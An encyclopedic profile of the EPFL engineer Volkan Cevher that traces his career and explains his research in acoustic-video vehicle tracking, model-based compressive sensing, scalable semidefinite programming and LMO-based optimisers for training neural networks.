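# Volkan Cevher: career and research, from Georgia Tech to EPFL's LIONS laboratory

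## What path led Volkan Cevher from Ankara to Lausanne?

Volkan Cevher, born in 1978, is an electrical engineer and machine learning researcher at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He directs its Laboratory for Information and Inference Systems (LIONS) and works mostly on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the settings that make a model best fit its data. He also works for Amazon as an Amazon Scholar while keeping his university post. His first research was on tracking moving vehicles with microphones, radar and cameras.

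The ETH Board, which oversees the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, promoted Cevher from associate to full professor of electrical engineering at its meeting of 4 and 5 March 2026, according to its announcement, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026). EPFL's engineering school also reported the promotion in *Two STI professors promoted* (2026). In August 2026, his EPFL profile page, *Volkan Cevher*, still listed him as an associate professor. Neither announcement gives a starting date for the new post, but the page had most likely not been updated.

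Cevher earned his B.Sc. in electrical engineering from Bilkent University in Ankara in 1999, as valedictorian of his department. He then went to the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, where James McClellan, of its Center for Signal and Image Processing, supervised his doctorate. He finished in 2005 and stayed on with McClellan for a postdoctoral year. In 2006 he moved to the University of Maryland to work with Rama Chellappa at the Center for Automation Research, and in 2008 to Rice University in Houston, where he worked under Richard Baraniuk and turned to compressive sensing. EPFL hired him as an assistant professor in 2010, and he has run LIONS since then. For his first two years at EPFL, he was also an assistant professor at the Idiap Research Institute, also in Switzerland, and he was a faculty fellow at Rice until 2020.

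Most of these dates come from EPFL's *Curriculum Vitae for Prof. Volkan Cevher*, whose latest entries are from 2014 and 2015, when he was still an assistant professor. It lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Maryland, while the later biography on his EPFL profile page lists him as a research scientist there. The CV is probably right, because it lists each post separately with the adviser's name. The biography covers Maryland and Rice in one sentence under the title "research scientist", which both documents give for Rice. It also leaves out his postdoctoral year at Georgia Tech.

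### Inference from incomplete measurements

Cevher's research ranges from vehicle tracking to the training of large models, and a good deal of his early and later work starts from the same problem, inference from incomplete measurements. This means estimating an unknown quantity from data that are noisy or too few to determine it without further assumptions. For example, if you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you cannot identify them, but if you also assume they are equal, both must be five. The answer depends on the assumption as much as on the measurement, so a wrong assumption gives an answer that looks certain but is wrong.

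Probability theory offers a standard way to combine the two. Write x for the unknown and y for the data. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x),

where p(y | x) measures how well a candidate x would explain the data and p(x) how plausible it was beforehand. In tracking, the prior plausibility comes from physics, since a car that was here a thirtieth of a second ago cannot now be across the field. In the compressive sensing that Cevher took up at Rice it comes from sparsity, the assumption that a few large coefficients describe the signal and the rest are close to zero.

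Acoustic tracking shows how incomplete the data can be. An array of microphones gives a vehicle's bearing, the direction its sound arrives from, but not its distance. A car 100 metres away moving at 10 metres per second and a truck 300 metres away moving at 30, on the same bearing and with the same heading, sweep through the same angles, so bearings alone cannot distinguish them. The bearings do determine the ratio of speed to distance, 0.1 per second in both cases, and Cevher's acoustic trackers estimate that ratio rather than speed and distance separately.

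His doctoral thesis was *A Bayesian Framework for Target Tracking using Acoustic and Image Measurements* (2005). Three papers he wrote with McClellan in 2004 and 2005 cover some of what such a framework needs. One describes bearing trackers for vehicles moving with constant velocity or constant acceleration. Another gives a fast way to start a tracker that has no previous estimate. The third, on "proposal strategies", deals with where a tracker with two kinds of sensor should look for its target. He used the work from all three in the system he published from Maryland two years later.

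### A tracker that listens and looks

Cevher's two advisers, McClellan and Chellappa, both co-authored *Target Tracking using a Joint Acoustic Video System* (Cevher, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2007), which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* that June. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work through a consortium on advanced sensors. Aswin Sankaranarayanan was then a doctoral student of Chellappa's. In his dissertation, Sankaranarayanan (2009) thanked Cevher and two others for helping him early in his graduate studies and for shaping how he went about research.

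The hardware is a fixed camera at the centre of a circle of microphones. The microphones pick up sound from every direction and use little power, but they give only rough bearings. The camera locates a target precisely but uses far more power, so in most cases the system uses the sound to decide when to start using the camera. Other groups had already combined sound and video to follow speakers in a meeting room. Vehicles outdoors are harder to track because they are far enough away for the sound to arrive late, and because no stored template fits every car in every light.

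For each vehicle, the tracker estimates a state made up of nine numbers. Only the microphones provide information about the heading φ and the logarithm of the ratio v/r of speed to distance. Only the camera provides information about the target's height in the image and the four numbers that describe how its outline stretches, shears and turns. Both sensors provide information about the bearing θ. The ninth number is the sound delay.

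The physics enters through a rule for moving the state forward. If the vehicle keeps a constant velocity for a short time τ, its new bearing is

θ′ = arctan[ (sin θ + τ(v/r) sin φ) / (cos θ + τ(v/r) cos φ) ].

If a vehicle at bearing 0° drives straight across the line of sight (φ = 90°) with v/r at 0.1 per second, its bearing after one second is arctan(0.1), or about 5.7°. A separate rule for the camera extrapolates the target's shift between the last two frames and adds more random spread when its recent predictions have been poor.

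Neither rule gives a simple formula for the probability of every possible state, so the system uses a particle filter. A particle is one complete guess at the state, and Cevher and colleagues used 1,000 of them in their simulations. At each video frame, thirty times a second, the filter moves the particles forward, weights each by how well it fits the new data, and then redraws the set so that good guesses tend to be copied and bad ones dropped. The estimate is the weighted average of the particles, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

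The filter weights each particle using both sound and video. For sound, a beamformer compares the signals across the microphones and estimates the directions the sound is coming from. The filter checks each particle against a one-second batch of these bearings, allowing for some to be spurious or missing. For video, each particle marks out a patch of the image, which the filter shrinks to 15 by 15 pixels and compares with a running record of the target's appearance. Part of this record changes slowly and part follows the last two frames, so it can adapt as the light or the angle changes.

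Once the state is fixed, a car's noise is independent of its colour, so the filter can combine the sensors by multiplying the acoustic and video scores. The bearing is harder to combine because the two motion rules predict it differently. With equal trust in both, the joint prediction is proportional to the square root of the product of their predictions, √(p₁p₂), which is large only where a bearing is plausible under both rules. To place new particles, the filter first draws a bearing from the region that both sensors support, given the latest data, and then fills in the values specific to each sensor.

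The paper includes a proof about this blend. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for equal trust it comes to

D(truth ‖ joint) ≤ ½ D(truth ‖ acoustic) + ½ D(truth ‖ video).

So the joint prediction of the bearing is never further from the truth than the worse of the two sensors' separate predictions, but it isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the better one.

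### Waiting for the sound

Light from a vehicle reaches the camera almost instantly, but sound takes longer. The delay is the distance divided by the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second in air, so a vehicle 340 metres away is heard one second late. If it is crossing the line of sight at 20 metres per second, it moves 20 metres in that second, and the bearing from the microphones lags the camera's by about 3.4°. In the simulations, typical errors were 1° for acoustic bearings and 0.1° for video bearings, so the lag would be much larger than either error. At the intended ranges of 100 to 600 metres, delays run from about 0.3 to 2 seconds.

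Cevher had worked on this problem at Georgia Tech with a different pair of sensors. In *A Joint Radar-Acoustic Particle Filter Tracker with Acoustic Propagation Delay Compensation*, Cevher, Borkar and McClellan combined microphones with a small radar, which supplies the distance that microphones cannot. The filter calculates the sound's delay from that distance. It uses the late sound to revise its estimates for the previous second, and the radar, with any sound that already applies, to estimate the present one. In their simulation, a vehicle turned at a range of roughly 300 metres, so its sound arrived about a second late. The filter followed the vehicle with the delay correction but drifted off the true path without it. The method works only if the sound is recent enough to give information about at least one of the two intervals. With one-second intervals divided into ten parts, the limit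 is a delay of 1.7 seconds, or about 580 metres.

A single camera gives no such direct distance, so the 2007 tracker has to infer the delay. It fits a smooth curve to the last second of acoustic bearings and another to the bearings it has stored from the video. For the same vehicle, the two curves should match except for a shift in time, which is the delay. The filter then tracks the delay as part of its state, increasing it as the vehicle drives away and decreasing it as the vehicle approaches, and pairs each new stretch of sound with the older video frames that match it. As a result, its estimates are as late as the sound.

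The delay also gives the distance in principle, and so a position on the ground, but an error of a tenth of a second leads to an error of 34 metres in the vehicle's position. Cevher and colleagues therefore estimated the delay mainly to keep the filter stable, and reported that the joint filter was prone to lose the target without this estimate.

### When one sensor fails

When the car drives behind a tree, the pixels in the best particle's patch stop matching the stored appearance. Once the share of mismatched pixels passes a threshold (40 per cent in the main test), the filter treats the target as hidden. It stops updating the appearance record, so that it does not learn to follow the tree, and gives every particle the same video score. Only the microphone data then affect which particles survive. Because both halves of the state include the bearing, these data keep the particles in the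 right direction. The target's height in the image, which only the camera can supply, grows steadily more uncertain until the car comes out. When the sound drops out, the filter relies on the camera in the same way.

The filter has to declare the car lost in time, or bark and leaves get into its model of the car's appearance. The authors also acknowledged that the filter is not guaranteed to find the car again if it looks very different when it reappears.

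They tested the idea on video of a real car that a tree hid for just under five seconds, running the filter 300 times with different random noise in the acoustic bearings. The video-only tracker failed when the car was hidden. The joint tracker kept the bearing throughout. Its uncertainty was about the same as with microphones alone while the car was hidden, and fell sharply once the car was back in view. Its bearings were slightly off afterwards because the car had turned and the filter locked on to the front end, which it had stored from earlier, and left out the rear. Recovery looks consistent across the runs in their plots, but they give no success rate.

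The main reservation is that the test combined real video with simulated acoustic bearings, made by adding random errors to the car's true bearing, with larger errors while the tree was in the way. Real microphones in a field also pick up wind, echoes and other engines, so their errors may be less regular. A second test, of two vehicles on an oval track, was entirely synthetic. In it, the filter followed both vehicles and estimated their delays, more precisely as they came closer. *Vehicle tracking using acoustic and video sensors*, by Sankaranarayanan, Zheng and colleagues including Cevher, McClellan and Chellappa, found on field data that adding video when the acoustic signal was weak significantly improved the tracking of bearings. There is therefore some field evidence that video helps when the sound is poor, but the evidence that sound helps when the camera's view is blocked still comes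 from simulated acoustic data.

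## What did he contribute to compressive sensing at Rice?

At Rice, Cevher worked with Richard Baraniuk and two students, Marco Duarte and Chinmay Hegde, on recovering signals from few measurements. Their main result, in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008), was that a recovery algorithm can work with fewer measurements if it looks only for the patterns that real signals tend to form. The authors are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate who did what. *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* published the final version in 2010, with Cevher listed at both Rice and EPFL.

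### Fewer measurements than unknowns

A signal here is a list of N numbers, such as the samples of a sound or the pixels of a photograph. It is sparse if only K of them are nonzero, with K much smaller than N. Few photographs are sparse as pixels, but many become nearly sparse after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its changes at different places and scales. The JPEG2000 format relies on this near-sparsity. A camera records every pixel, computes all N wavelet coefficients and then discards most of them.

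Compressive sensing avoids that waste by taking only M measurements in the first place, with M smaller than N:

y = Φx.

Here x is the signal, y holds the measurements, and Φ is a matrix with M rows and N columns, so each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of x. When Φ has fewer rows than columns, infinitely many signals fit the same data. Suppose x has three entries that add up to 4, and that the sum weighted by position, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, is 8. Then (2, 0, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 0) all fit, but only (0, 4, 0) has a single nonzero entry. The same two measurements would be enough to locate one nonzero entry among a million, because the weighted sum divided by the plain sum is its position.

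That trick fails as soon as there is noise, since an error of a few parts in a million can point to the wrong position. A useful Φ has to keep sparse signals well apart. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for every K-sparse x

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector and δ is a small number. Two K-sparse signals differ in at most 2K places, so if the condition holds for 2K-sparse signals, different K-sparse signals cannot give almost the same measurements. Matrices of random numbers satisfy it with high probability once M is of order K log(N/K). For sparse signals in general that order is the best possible, as Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt (2014) note in *Approximation Algorithms for Model-Based Compressive Sensing*.

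### Counting the patterns

The logarithm is the price of not knowing where the K nonzero entries are, because Φ has to work for every possible set of positions. If only m sets can occur, a theorem by Blumensath and Davies, which Baraniuk and colleagues built on, gives a sufficient number of random measurements:

M ≥ (2/cδ²) · [ln(2m) + K ln(12/δ) + t],

where c is a constant and the chance of failure is at most e⁻ᵗ. If every set of K positions can occur, ln m is about K ln(N/K) + K, and the usual count comes back. A smaller m means fewer measurements.

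Wavelet coefficients are a good case because they form a tree. Each one describes the change over a stretch of the signal, and its two "children" describe the two halves of that stretch. A sudden jump in the signal lies inside one stretch at every scale, so it produces a chain of large coefficients down from the root. Baraniuk and colleagues therefore allowed only connected trees, in which a coefficient can be nonzero only if its parent is in the tree. They proved that there are at most (2e)ᴷ/(K + 1) such trees with K nodes. This bound does not depend on the signal length N, and its logarithm is less than 1.7K, so the number of measurements M needs to be only of order K.

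If N = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, K log(N/K) is about 6,900 using the natural logarithm, compared with 1,000 for trees. These figures leave out constants, which may differ between the two cases, so the saving may not be exactly 6.9 times. The difference in growth is more informative, because doubling N raises the general figure to about 7,600 but leaves the tree figure at 1,000. At the original N, the number of possible patterns has about 3,400 digits in the general case and at most about 730 for trees.

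The other structure in the paper is the block, a group of J entries that are all zero or all free to be nonzero. For K active blocks out of N, the number of measurements needed is of order JK + K log(N/K) instead of JK log(N/K), because the logarithm applies once per block instead of once per entry. Microphone arrays like those in Cevher's trackers produce such blocks. Every microphone picks up the same frequencies from a source, with different strengths and delays, so each frequency is present in all the recordings or in none. *Model-based compressive sensing for signal ensembles* (Duarte, Cevher and Baraniuk, 2009) is a follow-up paper on such groups of signals.

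### The recovery algorithm

Fewer measurements are no use without a way to find the signal. Trying every pattern would take far too long, so Baraniuk and colleagues adapted two existing methods, CoSaMP and iterative hard thresholding, both of which improve a guess round by round. Their version of CoSaMP starts with an estimate of zero and a residual d equal to y, the part of the data still unexplained. Each round then goes as follows:

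1. Compute e = Φᵀd. Its entries tend to be large where the estimate is most wrong.
2. Find the signal closest to e that is a sum of two signals with allowed patterns, and note its positions. Plain CoSaMP takes the 2K largest entries of e, wherever they lie.
3. Add the positions that the current estimate already uses.
4. Find the values at these positions that best reproduce y, by least squares, and set everything else to zero.
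5. Replace the result with the closest signal that has one allowed pattern. This is the new estimate x̂. Plain CoSaMP keeps the K largest entries.
6. Set d = y − Φx̂ and start again.

Only steps 2 and 5 are new. Step 2 needs two patterns because the remaining error is the true signal minus the estimate, and each has its own pattern. With trees, the algorithm now picks up a stray large value far from the root only if the values around it justify including the whole branch leading there.

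If Φ satisfies a version of the isometry property for sums of four allowed patterns, with δ at most 0.1, then after i rounds

‖x − x̂ᵢ‖ ≤ 2⁻ⁱ‖x‖ + 15‖n‖,

where n is the measurement noise. The first term halves each round and is below a thousandth of ‖x‖ after ten. CoSaMP already had the same guarantee for all sparse signals. The new one covers only structured signals, but it needs fewer measurements.

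Real signals are rarely exactly sparse, and the paper's theory is most original in how it handles this. The best K-term tree leaves out some small coefficients, which Φ turns into something like extra noise. In the ordinary theory, the isometry property limits that noise, since any K leftover entries form a K-sparse signal. But the entries that a 2K-term tree adds to a K-term tree need not form a rooted tree, so the tree version of the property does not cover them. Cevher and his coauthors introduced a further condition, the restricted amplification property, which lets Φ stretch later leftovers more than earlier ones because the later ones are smaller. They proved that, for trees, random matrices also meet this condition with M of order K.

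### How much it saved in simulation

The main demonstration used HeaviSine, a 1,024-sample test signal made of a smooth wave with sudden jumps. The algorithms received 80 noiseless random measurements. Baraniuk and colleagues reported errors relative to the signal's magnitude, so an estimate of all zeros would have an error of 1.

| Recovery method | Uses the tree? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CoSaMP | no | 1.123 |
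| ℓ₁ minimisation (smallest sum of absolute values that fits the data) | no | 0.751 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | no | 0.627 |
| Iterative hard thresholding with trees | yes | 0.080 |
| CoSaMP with trees | yes | 0.037 |

Plain CoSaMP had a larger error than an all-zero estimate would have had. The tree version used 26 coefficients, and the best 26-coefficient tree for this signal has an error of 0.036, so almost all of the remaining error came from approximating the signal with 26 coefficients rather than from the missing measurements.

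Eighty measurements is, as the authors acknowledged, far too few for the standard methods, so the example exaggerates the new method's advantage. A test on 500 random signals per setting, each built from five cubic pieces, gives a better idea of the usual gain. The tree version achieved nearly perfect recovery with 3K measurements, 40 per cent fewer than the 5K CoSaMP needed. In a related test, standard recovery needed about K more measurements each time the signal length doubled, while the tree version needed no more. If that trend held up to a million samples, ten doublings further on, the standard method would need about 15K.

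Even the 40 per cent is slightly generous, because Cevher and his co-authors replaced each test signal with its best tree approximation before measuring it, so the signals fitted the assumption perfectly. On a 128 by 128 pixel photograph of peppers, which did not have that advantage, the error with 5,000 measurements fell from 22.8 with CoSaMP to 11.1 with trees, a real but much smaller gain than for HeaviSine. All the measurements were simulated. The tree version was generally slower than CoSaMP, though the two took about the same time at around 3K measurements. The block version was faster than CoSaMP.

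### Finding the closest pattern

The algorithm depends on steps 2 and 5, which have to find the closest signal with an allowed pattern. For blocks, this only requires ranking them by size and keeping the largest K. For trees, Cevher and his coauthors used a fast existing method, the condensing sort and select algorithm, and treated its answer as exact.

Cartis and Thompson (2013), in *An exact tree projection algorithm for wavelets*, pointed out that the method can return a tree with more than K nodes, because it solves a relaxed problem that can give some coefficients a fractional place in the tree. The recovery guarantees assume an exact answer, so the theory did not fully match the code. The simulation results still stand because they came from running the approximate method. Cartis and Thompson found the exact answer by working up from the finest scale and storing, for each node, the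 best subtree of every size up to K. This takes on the order of NK steps, a billion for the example above, while the older method takes about N log N, or 20 million.

Hegde and colleagues proved that in other cases the original approach can fail if step 2 or 5 is only approximately right, even for very simple structures. For example, if the best pattern captures only a small part of e, an algorithm that selects nothing leaves out hardly more than the best one does. It therefore counts as a good approximation, but it makes no progress. They fixed this by using two approximations, one that limits how much is left out and one that guarantees how much is captured. With both, the recovery guarantee holds again up to constants. For trees, Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) later showed in *Better Approximations for Tree Sparsity in Nearly-Linear Time* how to get arbitrarily close to the exact answer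 without exceeding K nodes, in time nearly proportional to N.

Cevher's group at EPFL studied which structures allow a fast, exact answer. In biology, for example, researchers may want to explain data by a few groups of genes, and one gene can belong to several groups. Baldassarre, Bhan and colleagues (2013) proved in *Group-Sparse Model Selection* that choosing the best few overlapping groups is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also found a large exception. If lines drawn between every two overlapping groups never form a loop, a step-by-step method finds the best choice quickly. The groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7} qualify because they form a chain, but adding 2 to the last group closes a loop, and the method no longer applies.

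Researchers usually get around this hardness by replacing the choice of groups with a smoother, convex problem. In *Structured Sparsity*, a 2015 survey from Cevher's laboratory, Kyrillidis, Baldassarre and colleagues warned that the smoother problem may not identify the smallest set of groups that explains the signal. This matters much more to a biologist who wants to know which genes are involved than to someone who only wants a clear image.

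### Signals that do not fit

The signal also has to fit the assumed structure. Baraniuk and colleagues showed that small departures from it do little harm. For an arbitrary signal, though, their guarantee again needs the full K log(N/K) measurements, and even then the error is only within a constant factor of that of the best structured approximation, which may itself be poor. For example, if a million-sample signal has one isolated large coefficient at the finest scale, a tree that includes it must also include the chain of coefficients above it. This uses about 20 places in all, most of them wasted.

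Someone also has to know the structure beforehand. Researchers knew that trees suit signals with smooth stretches and jumps because they had studied wavelets for years, but many kinds of data have no such ready description. Later work learns the structure from examples. In 2017, Bora, Jalal, Price and Dimakis proposed replacing the set of sparse signals with the set of all outputs of a trained generative network. Recovery then means searching for the network input whose output best matches the measurements. The mathematics stays close to the earlier theory. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, Φ must now preserve distances between the network's possible outputs instead of between sparse signals.

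Learning removes the need to specify the signal's structure by hand, but the signal still has to lie close to something the network can produce. Choosing the model's complexity also remains a problem. *Full-Model Optimality for Tunable Linear Generative Priors in Compressed Sensing* (2026) studies models whose complexity the user can set after training, when recovering the signal. The guarantees also rest on assumptions about the measurements that often do not hold in practice, according to *Active Learning for Conditional Generative Compressed Sensing* (2026).

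## What has LIONS worked on, and who has funded it?

At Rice, Cevher had shown that an algorithm can work with fewer measurements when a signal holds less information than its length suggests. In Lausanne he made that idea the subject of his first large grant, from the European Research Council (ERC), and extended it to computing time, memory and electrical power. The ERC has funded him twice more, and the latest grant, on models that keep learning, starts on 1 January 2027. Much of the laboratory's work relies on one mathematical tool, the linear minimisation oracle, which LIONS has used both to solve problems too large to store and to train neural networks.

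### The Starting and Consolidator Grants

The Starting Grant, called FUTURE PROOF, ran from January 2012 to December 2016. EPFL's news pages date it to 2011 and Cevher's CV to 2012, most likely because he applied under the ERC's 2011 call and the funding began the following January. The grant was €1.84 million according to the CV, which EPFL hosts, and €1,824,220 according to *FUTURE PROOF*, a page on which Fabio Disconzi republishes data from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

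The project examined whether the resources needed to collect and process data could depend on the information in the data rather than their volume. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists three lines of work: cutting measurements and computation towards the theoretical minimum, learning a signal's hidden structure from data, and building hardware that samples more efficiently. The laboratory's 2013 result on choosing groups of genes dates from these years and fits the first line of work. The hardware work included recording signals from the brain, where an implant has very little power for sending data. Research on such recording continued under the next grant, whose publications include a 2018 paper by Cosimo Aprile, Cevher and others on low-power wireless implants.

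The ERC next awarded Cevher a Consolidator Grant, in 2016, for a project called time-data. The grant was €1,931,574, according to *Time-Data Trade-Offs in Resource-Constrained Information and Inference Systems*, another of Disconzi's pages. The project ran from September 2017 to February 2023, ending six months later than first planned. In the project description on CORDIS, Cevher challenged what he called a "computational dogma" that an algorithm's running time must grow with the amount of data. He proposed treating data as a resource that can be traded for others, including time.

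In his work at Rice, for example, the plain recovery algorithm was simpler and generally faster than the tree version but needed more measurements, so someone with more data could use it instead.

Cevher's group tested its approach on medical imaging. An MRI scan takes less time if the scanner takes fewer measurements, so the group used training images to choose which ones to take. CORDIS's final report of the same title describes tests on real MRI data. It also lists work with materials scientists, which led to a paper in a chemistry journal, and new results on Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning a system when each trial takes a lot of resources. The report has no figures for how much time extra data saved, so it is hard to judge from it how far the project overturned the dogma. One of the grant's best-documented results reduces the memory needed for semidefinite programming.

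Other funders have supported the laboratory throughout. The CV, which stops around 2015, lists three Swiss National Science Foundation grants totalling CHF 916,000 and €100,000 from the EU's Marie Curie programme. The largest sum listed is CHF 3.0 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for a project on very high-resolution photography, but Cevher was only one of the project's leaders.

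### The linear minimisation oracle

Many problems ask for the point of a set D at which some function f is lowest. The obvious method is to take a step downhill and, if the step leaves D, to move back to the nearest point inside. For some sets, finding that nearest point is very expensive. A linear minimisation oracle is a subroutine that solves an easier problem. Given a vector s, it finds

lmo(s) = the x in D that makes ⟨s, x⟩ smallest,

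where ⟨s, x⟩ = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … is a linear function of x.

Suppose D is the Euclidean ball of radius ρ, meaning all points with ‖x‖ ≤ ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

⟨s, x⟩ ≥ −‖s‖‖x‖ ≥ −ρ‖s‖.

Both inequalities become equalities when x points exactly opposite to s and has length ρ, so for any nonzero s

lmo(s) = −ρs/‖s‖.

With s = (3, 4) and ρ = 10, the length of s is 5 and the oracle returns (−6, −8), where the linear function equals −50. For s = (300, 400) it returns the same point, because its output depends only on the direction of s.

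The oracle's output also depends on the shape of D. If D instead contains every point whose entries are between −10 and 10, the oracle returns the corner (−10, −10) for the same s.

The conditional gradient method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, builds a whole algorithm on this subroutine. It computes the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which f rises fastest, and moves part of the way towards the oracle's answer:

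x ← (1 − γ)x + γ lmo(∇f(x)), with γ between 0 and 1.

The new point is a weighted average of two points in D, so if D has no dents or holes, the new point is also in D and the method never has to move it back.

### Semidefinite programs too large to store

Semidefinite programming means optimising a linear function over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues, subject to linear constraints. It often serves as a tractable substitute for a problem too hard to solve directly. A standard example is MaxCut, an NP-hard problem that asks how to divide the n points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point i gets a label χᵢ of +1 or −1 according to its group, the task is to maximise the sum of (χᵢ − χⱼ)² over all links, which equals four times the number of links between the groups.

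The substitute replaces the labels with an n by n matrix X, whose entry Xᵢⱼ stands for the product χᵢχⱼ. X must have ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of such products would, but it need not come from actual labels. For a triangle, the best real cut has two links, while the substitute reaches 2.25 by setting every off-diagonal entry to −½. Taking signs from the solution's main eigenvectors then gives real cuts, which are often very good.

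The difficulty is the size of X, which has a trillion entries for a network of a million points, even though the network may have only a few million links and the answer is only a million signs. *Scalable Semidefinite Programming* (Yurtsever, Tropp and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm that never stores X. Cevher was one of the five authors, and the Consolidator Grant paid for part of the work.

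The oracle makes this possible. Let D be the set of matrices that have no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal adds up to n. For a symmetric matrix G, the oracle returns n·vvᵀ, where v is the unit eigenvector for G's smallest eigenvalue. This requires only one eigenvector, and the result can be stored as n numbers instead of n². For MaxCut, let L be the matrix that encodes the links, let z be the diagonal of X, and let y hold a penalty for each diagonal entry that differs from 1. Each round of the algorithm, SketchyCGAL, goes as follows.

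1. Form G = −L + diag(y + β(z − 1)). The first part rewards cutting links and the second penalises a wrong diagonal, with a weight β that grows from round to round.
2. Find v approximately, by multiplying G repeatedly by vectors.
3. Replace X with (1 − η)X + ηn·vvᵀ, where η is 2/(t + 1) in round t.
4. Adjust the penalties y according to how far z still is from 1.

Steps 1 and 4 use only the diagonal of X, which is n numbers long and which the algorithm can update separately. In place of the rest of X, the algorithm keeps a "sketch" S = XΩ, where Ω is a fixed random matrix with n rows and only R columns. Step 3 then becomes

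S ← (1 − η)S + ηn·v(vᵀΩ),

which does not involve X at all. At the end, the formula S(ΩᵀS)⁺Sᵀ, where ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, rebuilds an approximation to X. With R = 10, its expected error is at most 12.5 per cent above that of the best possible approximation built from a single eigenvector. This works well if a few eigenvectors describe X, as they often do when a semidefinite program has few constraints for its size.

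Yurtsever and colleagues tested the method on a single processor with memory capped at 16 gigabytes, to imitate a laptop. The largest MaxCut problem the method handled had about 22 million points. Its matrix would have more than 10¹⁴ entries and take up nearly four million gigabytes at ordinary precision, whereas S and Ω together take up about 3.5 gigabytes. Four standard solvers ran out of memory beyond about 10,000 points. The method did not reach the required accuracy within five days on nine of the 148 networks from the larger benchmark.

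That accuracy was low, since each run stopped once the objective and the constraints were within 10 per cent of their targets. This matters little for MaxCut because the final step uses only signs, and on a network of 10,000 points the cuts were excellent after a few hundred rounds. Computing precise entries of X would take much longer. Each further decimal digit took about ten times as many rounds in the experiments, and the theory guarantees only that it takes at most a hundred times as many.

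The usual way to save memory was already the Burer–Monteiro method, which stores a thin matrix whose product with its own transpose is X. It works well on many problems but can stop at a solution that isn't optimal, and other researchers had built MaxCut cases in which it needs a thin matrix with about √n columns. Yurtsever and colleagues solved such cases with R = 2. The main theoretical advance was that their guarantee covers every MaxCut problem.

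They also applied the algorithm to a microscope that records the brightness of light but not its phase, another case of inference from incomplete measurements. Brightness depends on the square of the unknown image, but it is linear in the matrix X of products of the image's values, so a semidefinite program can recover the image. From 225 simulated low-resolution pictures, the algorithm produced a good image of 320 by 320 pixels in five hours and a sharper one in 59 hours. They expected parallel hardware to make this much faster.

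### The IEEE Fellowship and other awards

Cevher became a Fellow of the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, on 1 January 2024. The IEEE gives this title to fewer than 0.1 per cent of its voting members each year. His citation, reproduced in EPFL's *Volkan Cevher elected IEEE Fellow* (2023), is "for contributions to model-based signal processing and semi-definite programming". It names no papers, but the first half almost certainly refers to the model-based compressive sensing he began at Rice, and the second to SketchyCGAL and the conditional gradient algorithms that he and Yurtsever published in 2018 and 2019.

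He had earlier received the IEEE Signal Processing Society's Best Paper Award for 2016, according to his EPFL biography, and a Google Faculty Research Award for 2018. The Google award is an unrestricted research gift that went to about 15 per cent of applicants, according to EPFL's *Google Faculty Research Award for Professor Volkan Cevher*.

### Training neural networks with the oracle

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights x to lower a loss f, which measures its errors. Usually nothing confines the weights to a set, so the oracle seems to have no use here. Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, used it anyway, to set the direction and length of each step. Cevher is the last of the six authors. Their update rule is

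dₖ = α∇f(xₖ, ξₖ) + (1 − α)dₖ₋₁,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + γ lmo(dₖ).

Here ξₖ is the random batch of training data used in step k, dₖ is a running average of the gradients, and γ is the step size. With a Euclidean ball, the second line becomes xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − γρdₖ/‖dₖ‖, so every step with the same γ has the same length, however steep the loss is.

The averaging has to come before the oracle because the oracle ignores magnitudes. Suppose the gradient for a single weight is −1 on three batches out of four and +5 on the fourth. Its average is +0.5, so the weight should go down, but applying the oracle to each batch separately would send it up three times out of four. Pethick and colleagues proved that, with averaging, the gradient shrinks on the order of n^(−1/4) over n steps, provided α falls over time. That is the best possible order for noisy problems of this general kind, but it is slow, since halving the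 gradient takes sixteen times as many steps.

The choice of ball determines which weights move. A layer's weights form a matrix, and their gradient is a matrix of the same shape, U diag(σ)Vᵀ, whose singular values σ give its strength in different directions. If the gradient has singular values of 100 and 1, a Euclidean step moves the layer 100 times further in the first direction than in the second. For a ball in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value, the oracle returns −ρUVᵀ, which moves the layer equally in both. Bounding the spectral norm of a step also limits how much it can change the layer's output for any input of a given size.

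Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, already took steps of this kind in a network's middle layers and used the standard optimiser Adam for the first and last layers. Pethick and colleagues showed that a basic version of Muon is a special case of their rule. Their method, Scion, uses an oracle in every layer, with a ball that suits the layer's inputs and outputs. One version also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which makes it a true conditional gradient method and keeps the weights inside the ball. Scion needs to store only the weights and one set of gradients, while Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight.

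Scion also scales each step to the layer's dimensions, so the best step size should not depend on the network's width. Researchers could then tune the step size on a small model, which takes less compute, and reuse it on a large one. The main experiment tested this on versions of nanoGPT, a compact open-source language model, with 64 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for 5,100 steps on web text. Scion's best step size stayed the same at every width, while Adam's and Muon's changed.

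The authors then took the best settings for a model with 124 million parameters and applied them to one with 3 billion. They measured the loss on text that the model had not trained on:

| Optimiser | Validation loss, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Adam | 3.024 |
| Muon | 2.909 |
| Scion | 2.890 |
| Scion without the weight constraint | 2.882 |

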